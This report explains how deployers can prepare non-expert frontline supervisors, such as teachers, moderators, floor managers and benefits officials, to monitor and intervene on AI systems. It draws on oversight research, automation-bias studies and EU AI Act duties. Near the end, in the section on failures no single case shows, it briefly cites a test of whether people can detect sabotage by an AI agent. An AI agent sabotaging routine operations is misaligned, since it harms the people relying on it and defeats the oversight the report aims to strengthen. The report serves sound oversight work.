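# Preparing Non-Expert Frontline Supervisors to Intervene on Deployed AI

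## Who frontline supervisors are and what intervening means

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers and auditors do part of this, and much of the rest falls to people who run the place where the system operates, such as teachers, community moderators, shop and warehouse managers, and public officials. These people are frontline supervisors, meaning they are responsible for the setting and can act on the system's behavior but have no technical training in AI. The vendor (the "provider" in EU law) supplies the system. The deployer, which may be a school, shop, platform or agency, puts it to use and employs or appoints the supervisor.

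An intervention is any action that changes what the system does or what follows from it. Interventions range from correcting a single answer to switching the system off for the day. Between these, a supervisor can override the system by replacing its output or decision with their own, pause it, take the task over by hand, or escalate the problem to someone with more knowledge or more power to fix it.

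Four hypothetical supervisors show how much the role varies. A teacher supervises thirty pupils as they work through mathematics exercises with an AI tutor on their laptops. She can open any pupil's conversation on her own screen, but not all thirty at once. A moderator of a large online forum can restore posts that an AI filter hid as abusive and remove posts it let through. A supermarket floor manager gets camera alerts on his phone about spills, empty shelves and possible theft, and the same software drafts the weekly staff schedule. A benefits official sees a score beside each application that estimates how likely the claim is to be irregular, and decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate it.

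If these people do nothing, the tutor's wrong explanation reaches the pupil and the hidden post stays hidden, but the benefit decision waits until the official makes it.

### Monitoring, intervening and the point of both

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

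"Deliberate" excludes much of what people call oversight. A teacher who happens to be in the room while pupils use an AI tutor is not overseeing it until someone gives her that role, trains her for it and fits it into the way the school works. She also doesn't have to do all of the oversight herself. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where developers study aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Frontline supervisors work mostly in real time. If the tutor keeps mishandling negative fractions, the teacher can correct her own pupils' mistakes, but only the vendor can fix the tutor, so she also has to report the problem to them.

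On this account, monitoring is a search for cues. A cue must be available to the supervisor, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the supervisor needs permission, skill, and an intervention that will still work in the time left. Whichever of these is missing, the visible result is the same, a failure that nobody stopped.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which oversight can succeed. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. If the tutor goes down mid-lesson, the teacher can carry on at the whiteboard as long as she knows roughly where each pupil had got to. Error detection is harder because the tutor is still running and still fluent. The teacher has to notice that it has marked a correct proof wrong and decide whether to overrule it. Synergy is the hardest, because she has to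 step in only where the tutor is wrong, and do this well enough that the class learns more than it would from either of them alone.

The evidence for synergy, where a human and a machine together do better than either alone, is thin. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed research results: people catch machine errors in some studies, but critics see little evidence that anyone can yet achieve synergy reliably. A deployer who is preparing non-experts should probably plan for handover and error detection, and not count on anything more.

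### Approving, watching and reviewing

Specialists often describe a supervisor as "in the loop" or "on the loop". The official is in the loop because no decision is issued without her. The teacher and the moderator are on the loop because the system continues unless they prevent or change something. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study in which human tutors reviewed students' chats with an AI, follows the researchers Baum and Laux in treating these positions as different in kind. On their view, oversight proper comes from someone outside the process who can correct it. A person who must approve every output is, on the same view, part of the process, and she provides no oversight if she approves as a matter of routine.

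*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval more highly, calling it the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and one that becomes rubber-stamping when volume rises. The disagreement is partly about words. Whatever her position is called, an official who approves eight contested claims a day with the file open in front of her can check them, but one who approves two hundred cannot.

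For supervisors on the loop, timing matters more. Watching live lets them stop a harm before it happens, but it requires continuous attention. Reviewing logs or transcripts afterwards lets them choose when to do the work and see patterns across many sessions, but by then the pupil has practiced the wrong method for a week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a more distant position, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review overall performance. This works at any volume but reveals individual harm late. The paper recommends combining these modes according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for high-value decisions or vulnerable people. In the supermarket, that could mean that the manager responds to spill alerts as they arrive, checks the schedule once before it goes out, and reviews a month of theft alerts to see whom the cameras repeatedly flag.

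A supervisor cannot approve each step when the system is an agent that plans and acts across a long task. If the scheduling software starts messaging staff and swapping shifts by itself, the manager cannot approve every message. He needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, and a record of what the software did.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor can effectively reduce risk if and only if four conditions are met. The example of the teacher illustrates each condition.

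**Causal power** is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report problems to the vendor. Watching alone is never enough, nor is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. The teacher has causal power if she can pause the tutor for one pupil or the whole class and correct what it taught, but not if all she has is a "report this answer" link that leads to an unread mailbox.

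**Epistemic access** means that the teacher knows enough about the situation to make a decision: what the tutor is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it, and what would happen if she did. She does not have to know how a language model works. She knows mathematics and her pupils, which is more than the vendor knows about her classroom. But she cannot follow thirty conversations at once, and she has no warning of the topics on which this tutor tends to make mistakes.

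**Self-control** here means that the supervisor can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. The teacher instead has too much happening at once. When two pupils are arguing and a third has no charger, the tutor gets whatever attention she has left. Being more conscientious won't fix that, but a second adult in the room might, or a tutor that she can safely ignore for ten minutes.

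**Fitting intentions** means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Most teachers do, but a teacher may let an AI tutor's doubtful answers pass if the school has paid for the tutor and wants to see high usage, or if she has to write an explanation every time she pauses it. People in badly designed jobs also sometimes do the opposite and overrule a system to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on job design, argues that designers cannot keep out people with bad motives, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good motives more likely.

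Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this definition, a teacher who cannot stop the tutor, or cannot see what it tells her pupils, is not responsible for the outcome. Critics object that oversight arrangements still shift the blame to her. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control.

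Sterz and colleagues base the conditions on conceptual argument, not a trial. They keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because settings differ, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The list is therefore better for finding out which conditions a particular supervisor doesn't meet than for certifying that she meets them all.

### Automation bias and complacency

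Even a supervisor with power and information may stop checking the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on that output instead of checking for oneself, as when a driver follows a navigation app's directions without reading the road signs. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with systems that perform well, since it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness".

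Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. For example, someone whose bank has never made a mistake stops reading the statements, though banks occasionally make mistakes. Rare checks may be enough when a system hardly ever fails and its failures do little harm. Judging how often to check requires knowing the failure rate, which the vendor is usually in a better position to know than the supervisor.

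This leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when food thaws because the battery in a freezer alarm died and nobody checked the thermometer. The moderator makes this error if he never looks at the posts that the filter let through. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's replacement for a correct surname. The official makes this error if she refuses a sound claim because its score was high.

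These mistakes call for different habits. To avoid commission errors, a supervisor has to examine the evidence before following the output. Avoiding omission errors requires checking even when nothing has prompted it, which is much harder to keep up on a busy day.

Another difficulty for the official is that people anchor on a number they see early and then notice the facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues describe two possible remedies. One is to make people think about the case for some time before they decide, which seems to help somewhat but makes the system less popular. The other is to show them the output only after they have formed their own view. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can also help.

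Trusting the AI too little also does harm. People sometimes overrule accurate and fair outputs. For example, a moderator who restores every hidden post also restores the ones the filter was right to hide.

### What EU law requires of vendors and deployers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the most explicit legal duties on these matters. Most of them apply only to high-risk systems, and they fall on the vendor and the deployer. None of the three articles described next places a duty on the supervisor personally in any of the four cases.

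The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the vendor to give deployers instructions for use that they can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and what may affect it, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The article does not mention a version for the teacher, so in practice the school has to turn the instructions into something she can use.

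The vendor must also design for oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which stopping does no harm of its own.

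Of the four conditions, this list covers power and knowledge fairly well. It includes attention only as awareness of a bias, and it leaves out the supervisor's intentions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Before using such a system at the workplace, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers, who may include the floor manager's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between vendors and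 deployers for mitigating automation bias as asymmetric.

Whether the four supervisors benefit depends on how the law classes their systems.

- **The teacher.** In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* examples, a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports feed into grades is high-risk. A companion for neurodivergent pupils that informs teaching but not grades is out of scope.
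- **The official.** Her case is clearer. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples class systems that flag benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even though a human case handler takes over from there.
- **The floor manager.** His software may be split. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reads the Commission's guidance as covering systems that allocate tasks by individual behavior or personal traits or that monitor performance, while routine low-impact tools can fall outside. A spill alert is probably outside, and a schedule built on each worker's speed at the till is probably inside.
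- **The moderator.** Content moderation is not among the high-risk areas in INNOQ's *Annex III* summary, so his platform probably owes him none of this under these three articles.

The classification depends on the purpose that the vendor states in its instructions and sales material (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026.

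In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the Act without changing them. For systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and public benefits, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

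A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. What matters is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a shop could buy scheduling software in 2029 and still have no duties under Article 26, provided the vendor first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it since. Mayer Brown called the position of public authorities unclear, but the adopted text requires vendors and deployers of systems intended for them to comply by 2 August 2030, so the official's score cannot stay exempt indefinitely.

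The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including the moderator's filter. Vendors and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, taking into account the setting and people's knowledge and experience, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. As of December 2026, this is the only duty described here that already applies. Until the high-risk rules take effect, a school or shop that wants usable instructions and a working stop control has to ask for them in its contract with the vendor.

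## Choosing which failures frontline staff should watch for

An AI system can fail in more ways than one busy person can keep in mind. Before a school asks a teacher to supervise an AI tutor, it has to decide which failures she should look out for, which belong to its own specialists, such as the data manager or the child-protection lead, and which to leave with the vendor. Three questions settle most of these decisions:

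1. Can the supervisor see the failure in the ordinary course of her work?
2. Can she judge that it is a failure, with what she already knows?
3. Can she act before it does harm?

The three questions condense the preconditions for monitoring and intervening that Gaube and colleagues set out. If the supervisor can see a failure in a single case, judge it, and act in time, she is the natural person to watch for it. Otherwise, someone else usually needs to be involved. A failure that shows up only across many cases should go to whoever holds the records, who would be the deployer for its own site and the vendor for all its customers. If she can see a failure but not judge it, she needs a specialist to pass it to. If she would always be too late, more vigilance won't help, so the vendor has to block the output or hold it until someone approves it.

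Suppose a forum's filter hides a post because it contains an insult that two old members have used for each other for years. The moderator finds the post in the queue, recognizes the joke and restores it within the hour, so little is lost. The same filter then lets through a post with someone's home address. The moderator can recognize that mistake too, but by the time he reads the post, other people have copied it. He can be responsible for catching the first kind of failure, but the vendor must be responsible for the second. He should still take the post down.

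Whether frontline staff can spot a failure depends on the set-up as well as the person. A benefits official can tell that a risk score is based on an old income figure if the claimant's file is open beside it, but not if the screen shows only the score.

### What tutors changed in the LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered help, which for 91 of the pupils was a pre-written hint. The other 74 got a live chat, which the platform assigned at random either to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

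The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers who knew the mathematics, and they worked remotely. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it.

Pupils did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor. They corrected their mistake on the second try 93.0% of the time with LearnLM, 91.2% with a human tutor and 65.4% with a hint. On the first question of the next topic, they scored 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% respectively. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM was always supervised, so the trial didn't measure how much the supervision added.

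LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the supervising tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. They changed the other 926, usually by a few words, and many of the smallest edits just removed an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%). LearnLM was instructed to teach by asking questions, and it tended to keep asking them after a pupil had the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the problem, and 19.5% adjusted the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

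The tutors also corrected five factual errors. One draft gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another included a foreign word in an English sentence. The other three drafts got details of the exchange wrong, such as which answer the pupil had picked.

The researchers report five errors in the AI tutor's 3,617 messages, or 0.1%, but they did not check every message for errors. They describe an audit of the full set, but according to their methods section, they only counted the approved drafts and examined the 926 that human tutors had edited. An AI model suggested the reason for each edit, two expert tutors checked its suggestions, and the team searched the results for harmful or false content. If a tutor missed a mistake and approved the draft, the results would not include it. The five errors are about 0.5% of the drafts that anyone examined a second time, and the error rate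 among the other 2,691 is unknown.

The trial therefore can't show which problems tutors missed. It is still good evidence for asking teachers to watch for problems with pacing and tone, which these tutors often noticed and knew how to fix. It is much weaker evidence that teachers can be relied on to catch wrong mathematics, even when they read every message, which a classroom teacher supervising thirty laptops does not do.

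### Expertise and wrong suggestions

Researchers can only measure what supervisors miss if they know where the AI's errors are. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) knew this because they controlled how often the AI was wrong. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, defined as specific and tied to effort. Each participant judged twenty examples without AI and twenty on each of four screens with advice from GPT-4. The advice was right 80% of the time. One screen gave only the AI's verdict, and the others added written reasoning, highlighting or both.

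| Share of judgments that were wrong | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| *Examples the AI got wrong* | | |
| No AI advice shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI verdict and written reasoning shown | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| *Examples the AI got right* | | |
| No AI advice shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Expertise helped a little against bad advice. Across the four screens with AI advice, tutors were wrong on about 70% of the examples that the AI got wrong, and the public on about 80%. (The published averages, 66.0% and 74.4%, are lower because they also count the screen without AI.) But tutors also rejected more good advice, which left them less accurate overall than the public. Both groups did worse than the AI alone. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept a bad verdict.

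The rows without AI are just as important for deciding what to assign. With no advice to mislead them, both groups still got more than half of these examples wrong, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing on a yes-or-no question. The tutors were also no better than the public at the task as a whole. Over-reliance made things worse, but people could not judge these failures even without AI advice.

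A deployer shouldn't assume from a job title that someone can answer the second question. It can check with a small test, giving a few staff a batch of outputs, some of them wrong, with the AI's own verdict removed. If they can't tell which are wrong, they won't be able to in a busy classroom with the verdict on the screen.

The experiment was narrow. It covered one kind of judgment, the tutors were 22 years old on average, and the AI's first five suggestions on each screen were always right, which may have led the tutors to trust it. A veteran teacher checking algebra would probably do better, but nobody should assume so without testing her.

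### Why child-welfare workers caught wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, did considerably better with a faulty system. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, calculated from public records about the family. A glitch corrupted some inputs, sometimes returning zeros in place of a family's history, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions.

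The workers responded to more than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they chose well. More than half of the cases they sent on whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and the evidence that they did so was clear only at the top of the scale. There, the tool labeled some cases as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all cases with that label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake.

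De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result largely to what the workers had besides the tool. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child. They also had time to look up the family in the records system, where the figures that the tool had garbled were still correct. And because they had learned the job before the tool existed, they knew how to reach a decision without a score. The participants in the praise experiment had a sentence to judge, the AI's opinion of it and some brief training.

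This suggests that the second question would be more practical if it asked what the supervisor can check the output against. A teacher might have a pupil's exercise book or last week's test. If the supervisor has nothing to check against, someone else should watch for that failure.

These findings are only partly reassuring. The study looked back at events and could not vary the conditions one at a time. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, and even a correctly calculated score is a prediction that may be wrong about a family. Workers who join after a tool arrives may never learn to work without it. The staff corrected many individual cases but don't seem to have found the glitch itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that workers might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

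### The case against relying on people

A skeptic could accept all of this and still argue that people should do as little of the checking as possible, because they make good systems worse. A lot of evidence supports this view.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person lowered performance considerably (*g* = −0.54).

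In one of the pooled studies, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were right 55% of the time. Together they reached 69%, so adding people lowered the AI's accuracy. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

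Newer evidence does not show the losses fading, though earlier results suggested they might be. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise capable AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers, and results differed widely between studies, but two largely separate bodies of research now show the same overall pattern.

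*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people could improve on an AI model's answers. Over 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items. The best rule for choosing between their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. On the items where the model's confidence was lowest, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers. This helped a lot when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong.

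When a question contains everything needed to answer it, and measurement shows that the AI answers better than the staff do, asking staff to second-guess the AI will tend to add errors. For example, if a school's AI tutor is better at algebra than its teachers, the school has no reason to make them re-mark every line.

### What local staff know that the model does not

Many other failures in a classroom or a shop happen because the AI lacks information that isn't in the question. The AI tutor has no record that a pupil joined the class last month and has never met negative numbers, or that she has been crying in the corridor. The scheduling software has no record that two of the Saturday staff can't be left alone together. The person is stronger than the AI on such matters, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that where the person was stronger, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI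 alone (*g* = 0.46). The research is evidence against general checking, but it supports giving people the part of the job where they know more.

The field evidence fits this. In the LearnLM trial, most of the tutors' edits concerned a pupil's patience and feelings or the context of a problem, and few corrected errors of fact. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which an algorithm helped child-protection workers decide what to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm shifted their attention toward information that complemented its own. In the paper's simulations, workers and algorithm together also did better than full automation.

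Dividing a task between the person and the AI seems to help in general. In the 2026 update, combinations that did this performed better than those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, since the studies may differ in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 set had fixed such a division in advance.

The laboratory studies may also underestimate people, because most gave them no feedback to learn from. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their decisions were right. In those ten, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the rest they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). The evidence is tentative, and no study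 had varied feedback on purpose, but it is a reason to prefer failures where the supervisor will see how the intervention turned out. A teacher who cuts short a line of questioning knows within a minute whether the pupil has relaxed, whereas an official who overrules a fraud score may never learn whether the claim was honest.

Local knowledge can also be wrong. A teacher may believe a boy is lazy when he is actually short of sleep, and override an AI tutor that was setting work at the right level. This is a reason to record overrides and have someone else review them occasionally.

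### Failures that no single case shows

Some failures get a no to the first question however good the supervisor is, because nothing in front of her looks wrong.

Bias across groups is hard to see in individual cases. The floor manager receives theft alerts one at a time, and each shows a person who might plausibly be stealing. Only a count over some months would show that the cameras pick out young Black men far more often than others who behave the same way. Without that count, even a fair-minded supervisor may not compensate for the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group, studied personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair.

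Bias is also hard to judge in principle because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, calling a decision biased presupposes knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and the vendor and the deployer may not agree on what counts as fair. That choice is too large to leave to whoever is on shift. The deployer should set the standard and have an analyst compare outcomes by group at its own site, while the vendor does the same across customers. The manager only needs to report suspected bias.

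Frontline staff are poorly placed to notice gradual drift. A system can get worse because the vendor changes the model or because the people using it change, but the weekly difference is too small to notice, and staff adjust to it. Detecting drift requires running the same test cases repeatedly and keeping the results. The vendor is best placed to do that, since it knows when it has changed something. A deployer can add a crude check by tracking how often staff override the system each month.

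Staff also cannot see a system's reasoning. An output does not show how the system arrived at it, and an on-screen explanation is just more output, which may not describe what happened inside. An AI tutor might accept correct answers because they match a stored key, without following the pupil's method, and every verdict would look fine until a pupil reached the right number by a wrong route. The stakes are higher with agents that act by themselves. Xu and colleagues tested whether people could detect sabotage by an AI agent in a small set of cases. The lay participants' majority answer was right in 42.2% of the cases, and the model's answer in 57.8%. People noticed sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, while the model did better with sabotage buried in routine operations. Neither is good enough to rely on, but only the vendor can test the system in bulk before release and examine its internal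 workings, so checking for these failures has to start with the vendor.

Responsibility for watching for a failure can change as people learn more. Once a vendor tells teachers that its AI tutor makes mistakes with negative fractions, for example, they can look during a single lesson for a failure they could not have spotted across thirty open chats.

### Eight failures of an AI tutor

The table applies the three questions to the teacher with thirty pupils. The owner is the person or company that has to notice the failure first, though someone else may have to fix it. A teacher who sees any of the eight failures should act on it, even if someone else owns it. Some failures would have different owners if classes were smaller or the tutor held each message for approval.

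| Failure | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor goes on questioning a pupil who has the answer and wants to move on. | Teacher | She can see the frustration from across the room and move the pupil on at once. |
| The tone is wrong for the pupil, such as jokes for a child who is upset. | Teacher | She knows the child and how the day has gone. The tutor has only the chat. |
| The tutor explains a method that the class has not learned or that clashes with the one it has. | Teacher | She knows what she taught last week, and the mismatch shows in pupils' written work. |
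| The tutor makes a mathematical mistake in one conversation. | Vendor | The teacher could judge it but will rarely have that chat open. Written work gives her a second chance to catch it, often after the pupil has practiced the mistake. |
| A pupil mentions abuse or self-harm in the chat. | School's child-protection lead | The teacher may not see the message in time. The vendor has to build an alert that reaches someone with the training and authority to respond. |
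| Pupils who are still learning English get worse help than others. | School's data manager | Each conversation can look acceptable. The gap appears only when someone compares results by group, and the vendor should make the same comparison across schools. |
| The quality of explanations slips over several months. | Vendor | The change is too slow to notice in lessons. The vendor can rerun the same test questions after every update. |
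| The tutor approves right answers without following the pupil's method. | Vendor | The verdicts look correct on screen. Exposing the fault takes many test answers that reach the right number by a wrong route. |

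## What the vendor should tell them

A teacher can watch for a failure only if she knows what it looks like, and the vendor usually learns that first. The vendor can test its AI tutor on thousands of questions and collect complaints from every school that uses it, while the teacher has one class and perhaps a week's experience with the product. Most of what she needs would fit on one page, but deciding what to leave out is hard.

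### What a usable briefing contains

The briefing should begin with what the system is and isn't for. An AI tutor designed for practice on familiar topics may be poor at introducing new ones. Supervisors need to know what a system is not for because staff find new uses for a tool. If a supermarket floor manager starts searching bags whenever the cameras flag someone, he should know whether the vendor tested the alerts for that purpose.

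The vendor should next tell supervisors where the system fails and what each failure looks like to the person watching. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term "behavior description" for a short account of how an AI performs on a recognizable kind of case. If the vendor tells a forum moderator that the filter often hides joking insults between regular members and labels them harassment, he knows which posts to open. He couldn't act on a warning about "reduced precision on informal registers". Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that help people decide whether and how to override the system, are easy to remember, and cover only common or serious failures.

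The supervisor also needs to know what the system does when its output is uncertain. Some systems stop and request more information, and some pass the case to a person. A language model may produce an unreliable answer that reads exactly like its reliable ones. A benefits official might need to know whether a missing income record produces a blank, a warning or an ordinary-looking score. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County sometimes calculated from zeros where a family's history should have been, and it still displayed a score.

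The briefing should explain what each control does and what it does not affect. A teacher who doesn't know whether "pause" stops one chat or all thirty, or whether it deletes the pupil's work, will hesitate to press it. She should also know whether correcting the tutor in one chat changes what it tells the next pupil.

The briefing should also cover what changed in the last update. Suppose a teacher knows the AI tutor is weak on negative fractions. If the vendor fixes that and doesn't tell her, she will keep correcting right answers. If the same update makes the tutor worse at ratios, she will trust it where she shouldn't. The vendor should send a notice whenever an update makes any part of the briefing untrue, but it doesn't have to announce every technical change.

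Finally, the vendor should tell supervisors whom to call, during which hours, how fast someone will answer, and what to do in the meantime. Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to give deployers much of this information.

### Testing behavior descriptions

Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions on 225 online workers. Each worker labeled 30 items in one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, naming what a satellite image showed, or naming a bird's species. A third of the workers had no AI. Another third saw an AI's answer to each item and were told that the AI was 90% accurate. The rest got the same answers and accuracy figure, plus a behavior description on 10 of the 30 items. For example, workers might read that the AI was right only 20% of the time on that type of item, or that it usually confused two particular species.

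The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide where it went wrong. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak category and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, but both groups with AI were told it was 90%.

| Task | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI | Weak groups, where descriptions appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 14 points higher (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) | No significant difference on short reviews or on those with many exclamation marks |
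| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference; people already corrected these errors unprompted |
| Birds | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | Better than AI without descriptions on two similar woodpeckers, no significant difference on two similar wrens |

In the bird task, people with descriptions did better than people alone or the AI alone. This appears to be the 90% bird result that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example of successful teamwork. If so, that success came from people who knew where the AI was weak.

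Descriptions seem to have worked in two ways. One was by helping people correct errors they would otherwise have accepted. People without AI could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well, but those who saw the AI's answer and no warning did significantly worse because they followed it. Adding a description brought accuracy back up.

To the researchers' surprise, people given descriptions also seemed to rely more on the AI for the 20 items that had none. On those items in the review task, the AI raised accuracy by about 14 points for people without descriptions and about 21 points for people with them. Once people knew where the AI was weak, they apparently felt safer trusting it elsewhere. That helped because the AI was right 95% of the time on those items. With a real product, an incomplete list of weak spots could make staff less careful about the ones the vendor missed, so the briefing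 should also name what the vendor has not tested.

A warning is useful only if the person can correct the error once warned. In the review task, people learned that the AI was usually wrong about a type of review, but they could not tell which reviews were fake, so they didn't know what to answer instead. They could have done well by reversing the AI's answer, since an AI that is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time when reversed, but the descriptions didn't include this advice. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and hardly needed the warning. A warning is worth including if the supervisor would probably miss the failure without it and can correct the failure once told.

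The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Each group had only about 25 people, and those given descriptions did not do significantly better overall on any task than those who had the AI without them. The woodpecker results are the clearest direct comparison. The descriptions also appeared beside the items they applied to, whereas a teacher has to remember a page she read before term. The vendor should show the warning on the screen when the topic comes up, wherever it can.

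People improved with practice. When they had descriptions, their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per item in the review task and 0.3 in the bird task. But descriptions made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. A school may therefore learn little about whether a briefing works by asking its teachers whether they liked it.

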